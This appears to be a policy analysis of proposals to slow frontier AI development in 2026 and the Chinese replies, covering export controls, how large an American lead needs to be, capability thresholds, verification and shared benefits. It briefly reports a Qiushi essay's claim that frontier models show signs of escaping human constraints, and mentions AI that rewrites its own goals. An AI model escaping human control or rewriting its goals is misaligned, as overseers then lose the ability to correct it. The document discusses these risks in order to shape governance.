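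### What the November sequel changed

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary promises to legislation. He proposed five principles for an American law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally.
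- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before they used a much stronger model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they made their models more capable.

The waiting period might shorten the American lead by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, a 90-day wait would delay research by about 15 days. If it would make research twice as fast, the delay would be 45 days. So the rule would slow companies most when AI was speeding up its own development most, which is the danger Amodei wants to prevent.

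Anthropic itself postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also planned to try a 14-day version of the wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Amodei's position on China changed less. He still opposed a pause, and he wanted to block China from importing chips and chipmaking equipment and from using data centres remotely. The US government had restricted large chip rentals two weeks earlier. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei now also argued the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, American companies can start slowing down before new controls widen the gap.

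Some American critics thought the new plan was too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Replies from China

Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote on X that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, but people still building their careers can't. He argued that a slowdown is a precaution for market leaders, but that a general pause could shut rising companies out of the frontier before they had a chance to compete. Exame (2026) dates his post to 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, so he was responding to the wider campaign for a slowdown, which employees of American AI companies had already joined with an open letter.

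Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen's technical work, was exasperated that Americans told him to slow down just when his side was trying to speed up. He told American executives to stop pretending they needed permission to operate. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, complained that the mission had been AGI one day and slowing down the next. He asked why the Americans always got to define the game and change its rules.

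Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, had mixed feelings about the race. In a blog post on 13 September, he wrote that AI might soon match his work, but that if he stopped, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He also feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he compared letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. Despite the offensive comparison, several prominent Chinese news outlets covered the post sympathetically, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

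Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. An editorial in the state-run Global Times went further, accusing Amodei of starting a "silent AI Cold War" to keep China out of global AI governance. The editorial also warned that excluding China would make people more likely to lose control of AI, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

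### Freezing the order and acting in bad faith

The critics' fairest argument, which holds even if Amodei is completely sincere, is that a slowdown would keep today's leaders ahead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the plan as a way to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers", according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Liu Dian of Fudan University pointed out that established companies can pay for safety tests and audits more easily than newcomers can. Outside China, Lee, a former president of the leading South Korean science university KAIST, shares this concern. He argues in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* that rules naturally favour the leaders if they are set before others catch up.

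How far a slowdown would freeze the order depends on its form. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries obey the same limit:

| Limit on both countries | Difference in capability | Effect on China's lag |
|--|--|--|
| Stop on the same date | Stays the same | China can't catch up until the pause ends |
| Halve the pace of progress | Stays the same | Grows from 7 months to 14 |
| Stop at the same level of capability | Disappears | China draws level after about 7 months |

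Zhang Xuanming's objection is strong against a pause on a fixed date but weak against a common ceiling, which the leader would reach first. China would still catch up under a ceiling, though it might take longer than seven months because its laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

Other critics accuse the Americans of bad faith. Global Times points out that Amodei published his essay the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion on the stock market. Anthropic had also signed large contracts for computing power, including one with Nscale for $45 billion. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecom expert Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down and said that each only wanted its rivals to. In the United States, the former White House AI official David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture",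 meaning companies' attempt to get rules that protect their own business.

The timing shows that Anthropic might profit from the plan, but not that Amodei disbelieves his warnings. Ma's prediction is easier to test, and the evidence since September mostly goes against it. Anthropic postponed pretraining, and OpenAI cancelled a model that failed its safety standards. Altman said that slowing down had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. These are the companies' own accounts, and a six-week delay is short, but they are evidence that the companies slowed their own work and didn't only want others to stop.

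Chinese distrust of Anthropic had begun earlier. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democratically elected governments, not authoritarian ones, should shape the rules for AI. In reply, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article by staff reporters at the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objected that the company had asked Washington to slow China's AI development when it could have called for dialogue. Four months later, many Chinese readers had reason to see Amodei's essay as another attempt to slow China's AI development.

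### Why room to slow down looks like containment

The chip controls that Amodei wants would hold China back to give American companies room to slow down. Chinese critics who call this containment are reading him correctly, because he wrote that the measures would slow China's progress. He wants to make AI safer, but a laboratory in Beijing that can't get chips loses the same computing power whatever his reasons.

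A longer lead would let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind, but the measures that lengthen the lead also give China a reason to speed up. If the Chinese government expects tighter controls next year, it should buy chips now and spend more on making its own. A Chinese laboratory that expects to lose access to rented chips should start its largest training run before that happens.

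A very large American lead could also provoke the kind of attack that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. China could also retaliate through trade. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

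Controls may still slow China down on balance, because it needs chips to go faster, however much it wants to. Zhipu reportedly delayed new models after the November rule on rented chips. The greater harm may be to the third step of Amodei's plan, because a government that believes its rival wants to keep it behind has less reason to trust the rival's promises.

An opposing argument is that a longer lead would help the United States negotiate, because a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept limits on it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress and their colleagues want to extend the lead partly for this reason. But Washington can bargain with its chip controls only if it is willing to relax them in return. Amodei, by contrast, wants to pursue cooperation while "holding the line on export controls".

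### How large a lead is large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that no American lead will ever feel large enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better.

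Test scores don't settle the matter, Qian argues, because people who accept that China is behind can always find another reason to worry. Qian examines six of these: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open models and the spread of AI through the economy. Most have little to do with progress at the frontier, and many of the claims are misleading:

- Several well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
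- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips.
- China collects a lot of data, but Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries pretrain on much the same material.

Qian concludes that the demand to get ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulation. Lee's article shows how this can happen. It cites the 2.7% gap on Arena as evidence that the balance could quickly reverse if Washington slowed down, even though that gap is a poor measure of real ability.

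Qian's question has an answer in principle. If only the United States slows down, it needs a lead as long as the extra time that safety work takes. But nobody knows how much time that is, so people who want a longer lead can always ask for one.

The best reply is that the United States may not need a longer lead, because an American slowdown would also slow China. ChinaTalk's analysis of such a slowdown starts from the Institute for Progress's estimate that top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put the American laboratories 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation alone closes about half of that gap, which would explain why the measured lead is only around seven months.

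Because China depends on recent American models, some kinds of slowdown would shrink the American lead less than others. If American companies tested each model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese laboratories would also wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. But capabilities would keep growing inside the American laboratories, so a release delay wouldn't prevent dangerous self-improvement.

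A limit on computing power would slow development more, but it would also shrink the lead. If having 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. An American laboratory that gave up half its compute would lose about three months, and one that gave up three quarters would lose about six and a half, nearly all of its lead. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, the United States could probably slow down and stay ahead even without a deal with China.

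The analysis is weakest in its estimate of how much China depends on American progress. If Chinese laboratories learn mainly from published ideas and their own experiments, slower American progress would slow them less. And if Qian is right that the fear is mostly psychological, a better estimate won't reassure everyone. Still, the analysis estimates how many months each measure would lose, which policymakers can compare with the lead they have.

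### What the two governments agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism to notify each other of AI incidents. The status of both was still unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

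Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account emphasised keeping AI under human control. According to VOA, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

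Chinese officials have still grown more concerned about AI. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main arena of great-power rivalry and urged stronger safeguards and global governance. The November essay in *Qiushi* that warned about human survival also said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

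Senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He also opposed restrictions "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Chinese officials seem increasingly worried about losing control of AI, but they want to make it controllable while it keeps advancing.

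Lee thinks Beijing's wish for political stability could make it more willing to accept an agreement. If advanced AI hacked state institutions or caused unrest through disinformation, the government would have strong reasons to restrict it. Such an incident in China might therefore change policy there more than an American essay could.

### Limits triggered by capability

Gao would accept restrictions on AI systems that can go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Amodei also wants the government to block models that pass certain thresholds without adequate safeguards, so their positions are closer than their public disagreement suggests. Fist and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI that does AI research. The government would decide in advance what level of automation is likely to pose severe risks, and would encourage companies that passed it to move resources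 from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

A follower should prefer a pause that starts at a set threshold to one that starts on a fixed date, because it could keep developing until it reached the same threshold as the leader. The leader has the opposite incentive, since it would have to wait while its rival caught up. The United States would probably agree only if it thought that crossing the threshold was dangerous for whoever did it first, in which case a longer lead would be worth little.

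The main weakness is that developers may not notice when they cross a threshold. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it. Gao's test is especially risky because a system that can rewrite its own goals may already be hard to stop. A safer trigger would have to come earlier, perhaps when AI does a certain share of a laboratory's research, but laboratories don't yet measure that share the same way.

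### Verification

Neither government is likely to accept a limit unless it can check that the other is obeying. Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators to check compliance within democracies, but acknowledges that verifying an agreement with China would be difficult. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a company was following the rules, but would also learn the company's research secrets. It is hard to imagine Anthropic giving that access to a Chinese inspector, or DeepSeek giving it to an American one.

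Fist and colleagues therefore want the United States to speed up work on technology that would let countries verify an agreement without trusting each other. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews methods that a country could use alone and others that would need its rival's cooperation. It ends with a scenario in which governments combine these methods, but only after a serious warning has alarmed them.

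In principle, inspectors could count chips or monitor how much power a data centre uses. Finding out what the chips are used for is harder, and changes in AI development have made it more important. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for later stages of training rose from about 5% to 55%. An agreement that covered only huge pretraining runs would now miss most of the computing.

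Lee offers the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as evidence that rivals can build institutions to manage a shared danger. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because they can weigh and track uranium, while anyone can copy a model onto a disk. China may also dislike the precedent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons while the others promised not to build any, which is the kind of frozen order that Zhang Xuanming and Ronny He object to. (China was one of the five.)

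In Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested a smaller first step. He wants mandatory reporting of AI incidents, as in civil aviation, and asked China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. This would give the September mechanism a task without slowing either country much. But a report comes only after something has gone wrong, and governments may hide the incidents that embarrass them most.

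### Shared benefits

A country that is behind has less reason to race if it expects to share in what the leader builds. Non-nuclear countries got a promise of this kind in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered them help with civilian nuclear power.

Xi has made sharing AI's benefits part of China's diplomacy. In July 2026 China founded an international organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. Euronews (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding document, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy joined. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years and urged governments to embrace open-source AI. Liu Shengyu thinks developers should also offer the most advanced systems openly and cheaply to everyone.

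Openness reduces the disadvantage of being behind, but it conflicts with limits on dangerous capabilities because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. It might be safer to share medical discoveries, or supervised access to a model while its developer keeps the weights private. The country that is behind would then have to trust the leader to maintain access, which the US government briefly tried to cut off for Anthropic's newest models.

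Xi's organisation also does little for China itself. It offers training to poorer countries, while China's leading laboratories mainly lack chips. American negotiators could offer to relax some chip controls in return for limits they could verify, but Amodei's plan would tighten the controls.
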